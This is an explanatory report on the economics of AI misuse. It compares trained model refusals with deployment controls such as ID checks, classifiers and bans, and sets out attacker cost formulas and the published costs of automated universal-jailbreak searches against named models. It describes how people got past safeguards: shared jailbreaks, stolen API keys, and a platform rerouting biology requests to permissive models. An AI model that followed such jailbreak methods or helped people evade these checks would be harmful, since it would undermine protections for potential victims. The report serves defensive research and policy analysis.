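# Attacker economics and deployment controls against AI misuse

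## A model's character and the controls around it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as writing malware, running a fraud or planning an attack with a biological weapon. Companies that offer chat models over the internet train them to decline such work. This training produces a model disposition, which is what a model tends to do with no outside check. The companies also use deployment controls, which are safeguards outside the model's own character. These include identity checks, limits on how much one account can use, smaller models that screen requests and answers, and staff who close the accounts of abusers. Both training and deployment controls take money and skilled people, and a developer has to decide how much to invest in each.

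### How a chat model gets its character

In pre-training, the developer of a chat model trains a neural network to continue passages from books, news articles, code and web forums. Predicting what a person in a text will say next requires some model of that person, so the network learns to imitate many characters, or personas. In post-training, the developer gives the network dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusts it to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, and that chatbot users mostly interact with that character. They are unsure how complete this account is.

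Some developers write down the character they want a model to have. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) and also uses it in training. *Claude's Constitution* says the model's values should stay the same whether it is helping with fiction, code or a painful conversation, and should withstand role-play and persistent pressure. The model must always refuse a few kinds of request, including requests for help with biological weapons. The document also acknowledges that training is imprecise and that the model will not always match the description.

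Persona robustness is how well a model keeps its trained character and values when users, deliberately or not, push it away from them. It comes in degrees and depends on the training method. *Open Character Training* (2025) compares several ways of giving a model a persona, then adds instructions to the prompt that try to break it. Personas that rested only on a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) broke often, and the model went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Trained personas held up better. This is evidence about depth of character in general, but it bears less directly on misuse, because the models that broke character returned to a harmless default and did not agree to help a criminal.

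### Two ways to describe a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. One can describe this as a failure of the model's character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Assistant Axis* that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its Assistant persona, and some jailbreaks work by moving the model away from that persona. Ordinary conversations can do the same by accident, which is called persona drift. If jailbreaks are failures of character, the obvious remedy is better training.

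One can also describe the same event as abuse of a service, as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, does in its usage policies. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the prohibited uses, next to threats, weapons development and destruction of property. Described this way, the event involves a customer with an account and a history, and the company can close the account without changing the model.

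Both descriptions can be true, but they imply that different teams should fix the problem. A researcher who uses only the first will tend not to ask what the attacker paid.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks a model to write ransomware, malicious code that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The model is hosted, meaning it runs on the developer's computers and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. Companies arrange their safeguards differently. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly full set for a hypothetical developer, and documents from Anthropic and OpenAI show most of these safeguards in real use.

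The user first needs an account. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks some users for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, for example when they try to use certain capabilities. An outside firm holds the images. At this point the company may know a user's name but not their intent, and it can only block access entirely. Often it knows even less. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

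The next control is the rate limit, which caps how much an account can send in a given period. Enforcing it requires counting usage, not understanding requests, so a single ransomware request will get through. But the limit can stop a user from rewording that request a thousand times, at least until they open another account.

An input classifier then checks the request. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels requests or answers as harmful and can block them. The hypothetical developer in the safety case rejects a flagged request at once and logs the incident. Real services can respond less severely. Fable 5 passes flagged requests to a less capable Claude model and notifies the user. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the prompt when a classifier flags possible malware, so that the model answers more carefully. An input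 classifier of this kind judges the text of the request, which may be ambiguous because a security researcher and a criminal can type much the same sentence.

If the request gets through, the response depends on the model's own disposition. The model can use the whole conversation, including what users say about themselves, but Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it typically cannot verify any of it. A user may claim to be a penetration tester, someone hired to attack a client's systems and report the weaknesses, and some people who say this are telling the truth. The constitution advises the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the identical message and to choose the best single response to all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine even if most senders mean ill, because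 the answer adds so little. This approach is sensible, but it shows the limit of what character can do, since a model that knows only the message must treat the honest tester and the liar the same way.

OpenAI has partly worked around this. Its GPT-6 Astra model refuses a wider range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI trained this adjustable boundary into the model (OpenAI's *Safety overview*, 2026). Disposition and deployment controls are therefore less distinct in practice than in their definitions, because what a deployment control reveals about the customer changes what the disposition allows.

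An output classifier can check the model's answer and block it before the user receives it. In the safety case, this classifier examines the request and the answer together, which helps when a harmless-looking question has led the model to write working ransomware. The check adds information about what the model produced, but it still provides none about the user.

The remaining steps depend on logging, although logging itself doesn't block anything. *Behold Mythos!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days to deal with malicious activity. The policy applies to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models that are at least as capable.

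Later review uses those records to examine many requests together. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries for each account, which can expose conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate. At OpenAI, automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff assess it, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. A company knows the most about a user at this stage, but the user may already have the code by then.

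The last step is a ban or a report to the police. OpenAI may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones, and users can appeal. It notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. These steps can go wrong, as they did before the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected the future attacker's ChatGPT account, reviewers examined it, and the company banned it for violating the usage policy. The company saw no credible and imminent planning and did not contact the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which the company discovered only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who return. O'Leary added that under its revised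 criteria, the company would have referred the first account to the police.

### Terms for measuring safeguards

A red team is a group paid to attack a system so that its owners can find and fix its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of the company's classifiers in which it offered outsiders up to $15,000, and 183 of them spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break the system.

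The prize was for a universal jailbreak, which is a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The contest was stricter, requiring one jailbreak to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody managed it in that round, though one team passed a similar eight-question test in a later public trial. Universality matters a great deal to an attacker's budget, because the attacker pays for the search once instead of starting again with each new question.

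Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a usable answer. Developers often publish the refusal rate instead. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The attack success rates were therefore at most 8.5% and 41%, since some of the answers the models gave may not have been usable.

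A false positive is a harmless request or user that a control wrongly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests or users wrongly flagged. A patient who asked Fable 5 to interpret lab results soon after its launch could easily have been a false positive, because Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions and diverted them to a weaker model. Anthropic knowingly accepted these errors so it could release the model earlier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an update that cut these diversions by about 85%.

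### Whether it holds, and what it costs to get past

People judge a model's disposition by whether it holds, so the natural test is to try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a strict version of this test, in which an automated attacker gets *n* attempts and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help on every one. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the production safeguards, and states in the card that these tests measure only one layer of its defenses.

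This is a hard standard to meet. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.915ⁿ, which is 59% for ten attempts and 83% for twenty. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only an illustration. But if retries are free, a patient attacker can get past a model that refuses nearly every attempt.

Deployment controls are judged differently, by their evasion cost, which is the money, time and accounts an attacker uses to get past them. Clymer and colleagues propose recording how many harmful requests each member of a red team fulfills against the hours that member spends evading safeguards. Bans are not expected to hold forever, so the testers count them as delays. When a member does something that would have earned a ban, the testers leave the account open and add hours to that person's total.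 A separate team works out how many hours to add by trying to get around the identity checks.

Whether safeguards delay an attacker long enough depends on uplift, the extra harm the attacker can do with the model beyond what other tools allow. If breaking the safeguards takes more time than the model's answer would save, a rational attacker will use other tools.

The two standards are connected. Assuming the same 8.5% chance of success per attempt, an attacker needs about twelve attempts on average. If the service closes an account after every three refusals, those attempts use up about four accounts. A more robust model or a stricter ban would raise that number, and a tougher identity check would make each account more expensive. The model's character therefore adds to this attacker's costs, as the controls do. Robustness can't be converted into costs this way when there is no attacker,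 as when a distressed user's conversation draws the model out of character, because nobody is weighing costs.

Developers and researchers have invested too much in either a model's character or the controls around it if the last dollar spent there would have prevented more harm on the other. A company could spend a year raising its model's refusal rate by a few points while banned users return within minutes. It could also add classifiers and identity checks that turn away nurses and security researchers, while the model still complies with harmful requests on any subject the classifiers do not cover.

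Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently invested in the model's own behavior as well as the controls around it. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards, which include training as well as classifiers. Askell and colleagues tell the model that it does not have to act as the last line of defense against misuse. OpenAI concentrated on system-level safeguards for GPT-5.6, then invested further in the model's own refusals for Astra. When OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever", it is referring to harmful actions the model might take by itself, not to misuse by a determined customer.

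## How an attacker weighs cost, payoff and alternatives

Evasion cost deters an attacker only if it is large compared with what the attacker expects to gain. A swindler who hopes to make $500 from a scam won't spend $1,000 on accounts and labor to get a model's help with it, but an intelligence agency could easily afford the expense. The attacker's other options matter too, because someone who finds one service too expensive can try another.

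### The decision rule

A rational attacker will misuse a given AI service if two conditions hold:

*pV* > *C* + *L*

*pV* − *C* − *L* > *A*

Here *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds and *V* is the payoff if it does. *C* is the evasion cost. *L* is the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught times the punishment). *A* is the net gain from the attacker's best alternative, such as a different model, ordinary hacking tools or a hired programmer. Other expenses, such as finding victims and laundering money, also reduce the attacker's gain, but the formula omits them because deployment controls do not change them.

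Suppose a fraudster has a 50% chance of making $2,000 with the help of a well-guarded model, for an expected payoff of $1,000. Evading the safeguards costs $300, and a 1% chance of a $20,000 fine adds an expected penalty of $200. The attack is worth $500 on average, so it meets the first condition. Now suppose a weaker model with no safeguards offers a 40% chance of success at a cost of $50, with the same expected penalty. That attack is worth $550, so the fraudster will choose it. The safeguards drove the fraudster away from the better model, but they reduced the expected fraud by only a fifth, from $1,000 to $800.

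Refusals, classifiers and bans mainly raise *C* in the formula, while an identity check can also raise *L*, since it may give the police a name. Attackers can lower these terms again, and some do so by stealing API keys, which are credentials that let software use a model and charge the owner's account. The thief then pays nothing for usage, and the activity appears to come from the legitimate customer.

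### Making attacks unprofitable

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that criminals who want money face a profit constraint: their average gain, counting failures as well as successes, must exceed their costs. Security engineers have traditionally imagined an attacker who tries every available method until one works, so that the defender has to block them all. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, objects that this cannot describe the internet as a whole, because there are far too few attackers for each of its two billion users to face a determined one, and most people who ignore security advice escape regular harm.

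Florêncio and Herley point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Many people with weak passwords are safe because attacking people like them loses money on average. This reasoning belongs to security economics, a field that the computer scientist Ross Anderson helped found in the early 2000s. Defenders facing criminals who want money only need to make attacks unprofitable, which is more achievable than making them impossible.

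*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traced everything a spammer needs to turn an email into a sale, partly by buying the advertised goods. Three banks handled the payments for 95% of the products, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), and spammers rarely changed banks because doing so was expensive. In slides about the project, co-author Savage (2013) explains that the team was looking for the resource with the largest effect on profits and the highest switching cost. He estimates that profit in the spam trade is 16.3% of revenue. At that margin, raising total costs by about a fifth would eliminate the profit, even if no emails were blocked. Virus Bulletin was cautious about what closing the banks would achieve, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

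Some attacks take too much labor to be profitable, and AI reduces that labor. Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, whose costs barely rise as the number of victims grows, from attacks that need fresh effort for each victim. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, he argues that an attacker who works on victims individually must find unusually valuable ones to make up for reaching so few. He counted the patient manipulation of scam victims as individual work, but a chat model can now do much of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that autonomous AI cuts the skill and labor each hacking campaign needs while leaving the potential payoffs about the same. Targets that were once barely worth attacking become profitable. Deployment controls can partly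 restore attackers' costs, but only for those who use a service that has such controls.

### Paying for a jailbreak once

An attacker's evasion cost has a fixed part and a part that grows with each request. Finding a universal jailbreak is a fixed cost, while spending on usage fees and replacement accounts grows roughly in proportion to the number of requests. If finding the jailbreak costs *F*, each request adds *c*, and the attacker makes *n* requests, the average cost per request is *F*/*n* + *c*.

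Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a one-time search costs $10,000 and each request costs $2. An attacker with ten questions would pay $1,002 per question, enough to put off most people, while an attacker with a thousand questions would pay $12 per question.

Selling the jailbreak spreads the fixed cost further. If the finder sells it to 50 buyers for $300 each, the sales bring in $15,000, which leaves a $5,000 profit after the cost of the search. A buyer with ten questions pays $32 per question, compared with $1,002 for someone who does the search alone. If the finder posts the jailbreak on a public forum, everyone else pays $2 per question, including people who could never have afforded the search. The cost of finding a jailbreak is therefore a poor guide to the cost of using one.

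Sharing a jailbreak also raises the risk of detection because, as Herley notes, mass-scale attacks are hard to hide and alert defenders. Fifty buyers sending requests with the same peculiarity are easier to notice than one careful user. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after 20 sales, the finder has taken in $6,000 but is still $4,000 short of breaking even, and must start the next search from scratch. A developer can therefore make the trade unprofitable by blocking jailbreaks sooner, even if it cannot make them harder to find.

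### What a jailbroken answer is worth

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still get a poor answer. Earlier researchers found that complex jailbreaks made models perform worse, which they called the jailbreak tax. In the decision rule, this tax lowers *V*, or *p* if the attack needs a correct answer. It would be a useful extra defense because the developer would not have to build it.

The jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when jailbroken, is much smaller on stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to think as long as possible, lost 7.7%. If the payoff fell in proportion, an attack worth $1,000 would be worth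 $669 with jailbroken Haiku and $923 with Opus. The strongest automated attack reduced Opus's performance by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, however. The models' performance fell more on questions that required reasoning than on those that required recall. In a preliminary experiment on a longer agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell by 40% on average. An attacker who wants facts can probably ignore the loss in performance from jailbreaking, but it may still matter to one who wants a jailbroken model to work alone for hours.

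### A fraud business, a novice and a state

One company in Anthropic's report, an app studio based in China, fits the profit constraint well. It operated more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people on the apps. Users bought in-app coins to keep messaging, and the studio hired some real people for video calls and other tasks the model could not do.

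The studio needed no jailbreak. Its instructions looked like an ordinary role-play or companionship service, and Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange that Anthropic sampled. With *p* close to 1, refusals did almost nothing to protect the victims, but the studio's high volume made it vulnerable to higher costs. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, so each extra cent per message would have cost the studio $23,600. If its margins were like the spammers', a modest rise in the price of accounts could have hurt it badly.

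Other criminals can bear much higher costs and still expect a profit. A Russian-speaking hacker in the same report stole data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, by extortion or sale. Even a 5% chance of collecting the lower sum is worth $75,000. Few deployment controls add that much to an attacker's costs, so attackers who seek profit are not necessarily easy to deter.

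A lone novice who wants to kill many people, perhaps with a biological weapon, is a harder case for the theory. The payoff isn't money, and the attacker may value it so highly that almost any chance of success seems worthwhile. Herley recognizes that if the gain were infinite, the profit constraint would rule out no attacks, and the defender would again have to block every one. The expected penalty may not deter such an attacker much either, since someone planning a massacre may accept prison or death.

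But the novice still has a limited budget, and a person with $2,000 in savings cannot pay for a $10,000 search, however much they want the result. Limited skill is also an obstacle, because the novice must recognize a wrong answer and then do the physical work. Controls can therefore stop this attacker by keeping the total cost above what they can pay, without making the attack unprofitable. A free, shared jailbreak is especially dangerous here because it removes the one expense the novice could not afford, whereas it only improves a fraud business's profit margin.

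None of the five biology cases in Anthropic's report involves an unskilled attacker. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Computer crime provides better evidence about unskilled attackers. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Analysts matched each account's activity to a standard catalog of attack techniques. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is no longer a good indicator of skill. Two-thirds of the accounts used AI to write malware, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered.

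Anthropic also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a longer account of the same study, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They found only a weak correlation (0.28) between technical skill and the rest of the score. Their sample included only accounts that Anthropic had caught and that left enough detail to analyze. The figures suggest that AI has made skill less of a barrier for attackers, but they cannot show how many people the safeguards deterred.

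The September report describes a French-speaking hacktivist who, working alone and without a profit motive, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. They also used tens of millions of stolen records to build a search engine that exposed people linked to a political movement. Because the month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, higher usage prices would have made no difference to the hacktivist, and there was no account in their own name to close.

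A state group has the budget a novice lacks. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation, apparently connected to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard, that targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Detection used to force such groups to spend time on new tools, and automation saves them much of that time.

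Evading controls would not plausibly cost enough to deter a state from spying on a wartime enemy. Legal penalties are also a weak deterrent when operators are protected by the government they work for. States have good alternatives too, including their own programmers and models. One researcher with links to the Chinese military ran a privately hosted model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defenses. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account. Controls can still slow such groups down and expose them. Anthropic learned about these projects because their builders used its service, and it often passes what it finds to governments and other companies.

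### Moving to another model

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer had already built a system to send requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to route biology questions to more permissive models and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude.

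In the other case, a researcher outside the US spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help, with much less uplift than a stronger model would have given. The classifiers seem to have made Claude much less useful to the project, though they did not end it.

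The value of a control therefore depends on the gap between the guarded model and the best one the attacker can still use. If the two are equally good, cutting off access to the guarded model prevents nothing. Savage's advice to look for a high switching cost supports this. A spammer who lost a bank had trouble finding another, but a programmer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. A single AI company is a poor bottleneck unless its models are clearly better than the rest.

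Open-weight models limit how large the gap can be. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, where no company can screen requests or close accounts. Refusal training remains, but users can often remove it. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

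Other estimates are broadly similar, though they depend on the test:

| Source | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

The October figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is for GLM-5.3, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Public benchmarks may overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The gap also varies by task. GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws but trailed both at writing code to exploit them, according to Axios's *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026).

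How much harm a lag prevents depends on how much models improve during it, not just on its length in months. If models improve slowly for half a year, a six-month-old model is nearly as dangerous as a new one, but after a sudden jump it may be far behind. AISI saw such a jump in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its estimate does not predict when open models will match those models. Older models can also be dangerous enough already. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Controls on Fable 5 do not stop attackers from using GLM-5.3 this way.

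Open models can be cheaper as well as less restricted. AISI estimated that a long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others. In the decision rule, an attacker who switches to an open model accepts a lower chance of success in exchange for lower costs overall and almost no evasion cost.

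Even so, many attackers go to considerable trouble to use the best closed models. They buy stolen keys and pay resellers, and the Russian-speaking extortionist tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. People don't usually do this for something they can replace for free, so the better performance is evidently worth paying for. But Anthropic sees only the attackers who come to Claude. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An attacker who starts with such tools may never appear in a closed developer's records.

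The months of delay between closed and open models help most where defenders can use them. A software company can use a closed model to find and fix flaws before criminals can get an equally capable open model. That argument is weaker for biological weapons, because vaccines take time to develop and can't be distributed over the internet like software fixes. AISI's estimate covers only hacking, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

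## What an automated search for a jailbreak costs

The price of finding a jailbreak partly determines whether a novice with $2,000 in savings can get past a model's safeguards. Developers usually publish a refusal rate or an attack success rate, but these don't measure that price.

### Why a success rate needs a price

Suppose an attacker asks two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. The first complies on the first attempt and the second on the tenth. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out that a test allowing ten attempts gives both models a 100% attack success rate, although the second took ten times as much effort to break.

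*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI found a way past the safeguards of every leading model it tested, a success rate of 100%. But the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the cost rose from about $8 to $350, which a comparison of success rates alone would not show.

A success rate also depends on how much the testers let the attacker do. Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and again with attacks that continued the conversation. Single-message attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%), but in longer conversations the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in longer conversations than on single messages.

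A computer with unlimited time can guess any ordinary encryption key, so cryptographers have long measured security by how much computation the guessing would take, which they call the work factor. In 2026, two groups applied this idea to jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimated the dollar cost of finding one, and Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation required.

### How FAR.AI ran its search

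FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Few of these work alone, so the group wrote software to combine them. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. The group tested 1,500 candidates. The software drew 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

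FAR.AI targeted Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 through the companies' ordinary APIs. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. Half asked for dangerous technical details without giving a purpose, and half stated a harmful purpose.

A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it got usable answers to at least 54 of the 72 requests in one domain (75%). This standard is looser than that of Anthropic's contest, where a jailbreak had to work on all ten questions.

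Testing every candidate on every request would have meant sending 540,000 requests per model, so FAR.AI tested in stages. It first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain. If a candidate worked on at least four of them, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests in that domain, and if it worked on at least half of those, on all 72 in the domain. The first stage alone took 60,000 requests per model.

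Software judged each answer by checking whether the model had complied, whether the answer was on topic, and whether it contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. To test the software, FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 answers by hand. The software wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, a jailbreak that worked 90% of the time would score about 69% and not count as universal. FAR.AI therefore probably undercounted universal jailbreaks, which makes each one look more expensive than it was.

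### The cost formula

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker on a budget who takes the candidates in random order. The attacker tries each one on a few requests, tests the promising ones thoroughly, and stops at the first that proves universal. The expected cost is:

*price per attempt* × *attempts per candidate* × *candidates tried* × *duplicate correction*

The price per attempt is what the provider charges for the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out.

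Every candidate gets eight attempts in the quick screen. A candidate that passes gets 95 more, for a total of 103, because the attacker wants to be sure that the jailbreak is reliable. A standard power calculation gives 103 as the smallest sample with which a statistical test has at most a 5% chance of accepting a candidate whose true success rate is 75%, and an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%. (FAR.AI's own last stage used 72 requests, so the 103 applies only to the imagined attacker.) If a share *s* of candidates passes the screen, the average is 8 + 95*s* attempts per candidate.

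The number of candidates an attacker has to try depends on how common working jailbreaks are. If one candidate in 100 works, an attacker who picks at random will need 100 tries on average.

The cost formula corrects for duplicates because ten working jailbreaks that are all variations on one idea expose a model less than ten unrelated ones. A simple count would treat the two cases alike. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two candidates by dividing the number of techniques both use by the number that at least one uses. Suppose only two candidates work, equally well, and they share two techniques out of four. Their overlap is 0.5, so the formula counts them as 1.33 independent successes instead of 2, which multiplies the cost by 1.5. The multiplier would be 1 with no overlap and 2 with identical candidates.

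### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Each attempt costs $0.05, 5% of candidates pass the screen, one candidate in 100 is a universal jailbreak, and the duplicate correction is 1.5.

- Attempts per candidate: 8 + (0.05 × 95) = 12.75
- Total attempts: 12.75 × 100 × 1.5 ≈ 1,900
- Total cost: 1,900 × $0.05 ≈ $96

The quick screen saves the attacker a lot of money. Without it, every candidate would need 103 attempts, and the search would take 15,450 attempts and cost about $770. A developer can raise the cost again by making working jailbreaks rarer. If only one candidate in 1,000 worked and nothing else changed, the search would cost about $960 even with the screen.

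This total includes only usage fees. If the provider closed accounts during the search, the attacker would also have to pay for replacements.

### What the search cost on each model

FAR.AI's best-known figures are $58 for a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 for one on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are simple averages and do not come from the formula. FAR.AI divided what it spent on the random candidates by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which was 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini. That implies it spent roughly $3,700 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The random search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

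An average of this kind is a poor guide for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, since it treats near-duplicates as separate finds. The formula gives higher prices:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
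| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The estimated cost depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok's cyber domain, while the formula gives $206. The announcement also wrongly presents $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain. That figure is an average for jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

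A novice with $2,000 could afford even the most expensive search that succeeded, and the expense would be negligible for a fraud business. If an attacker uses the result of a $102 search for ten questions, the search adds about $10 to the cost of each answer.

Experience makes the search even cheaper. Of the 500 candidates the red-teamer put together, 385 (77%) were universal in at least one domain on Grok and 231 (46%) were on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random candidates. Someone with the same judgment would need to try only one or two candidates on Grok to find one that worked. Even the red-teamer's candidates included no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

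Biology is the exception among the weaker models. The red-teamer's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, suggests two reasons in an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* Developers started with biology and have had more time to refine their safeguards there, which takes about a year. It is also easier to separate dangerous from harmless information in biology than in chemistry, where the names of the weapons are public and the sensitive part is manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses.

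FAR.AI also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak to see how many the providers blocked before the model could answer. Google's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests and SpaceXAI's blocked at least 80%, but neither blocked any cyber requests. On both services, the search failed in biology, where the providers' filters were most active.

Filters of this kind don't explain every result, however. OpenAI's service blocked less than 3% of the chemical requests before GPT-5.6 Sol could answer, and the search found no universal jailbreak there either. The model's own refusals may have stopped the attacks, or a later control may have. FAR.AI's prices are for each company's whole service, so they can't be used to separate the effect of the model's disposition from that of the controls around it.

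### Why $14,200 is not an estimate

When no candidate works, the formula breaks down because it implies that the attacker would have to try infinitely many. Timm and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound on the cost using the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such candidates would succeed. (If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.) Using this upper limit as the success rate gives the lowest plausible cost.

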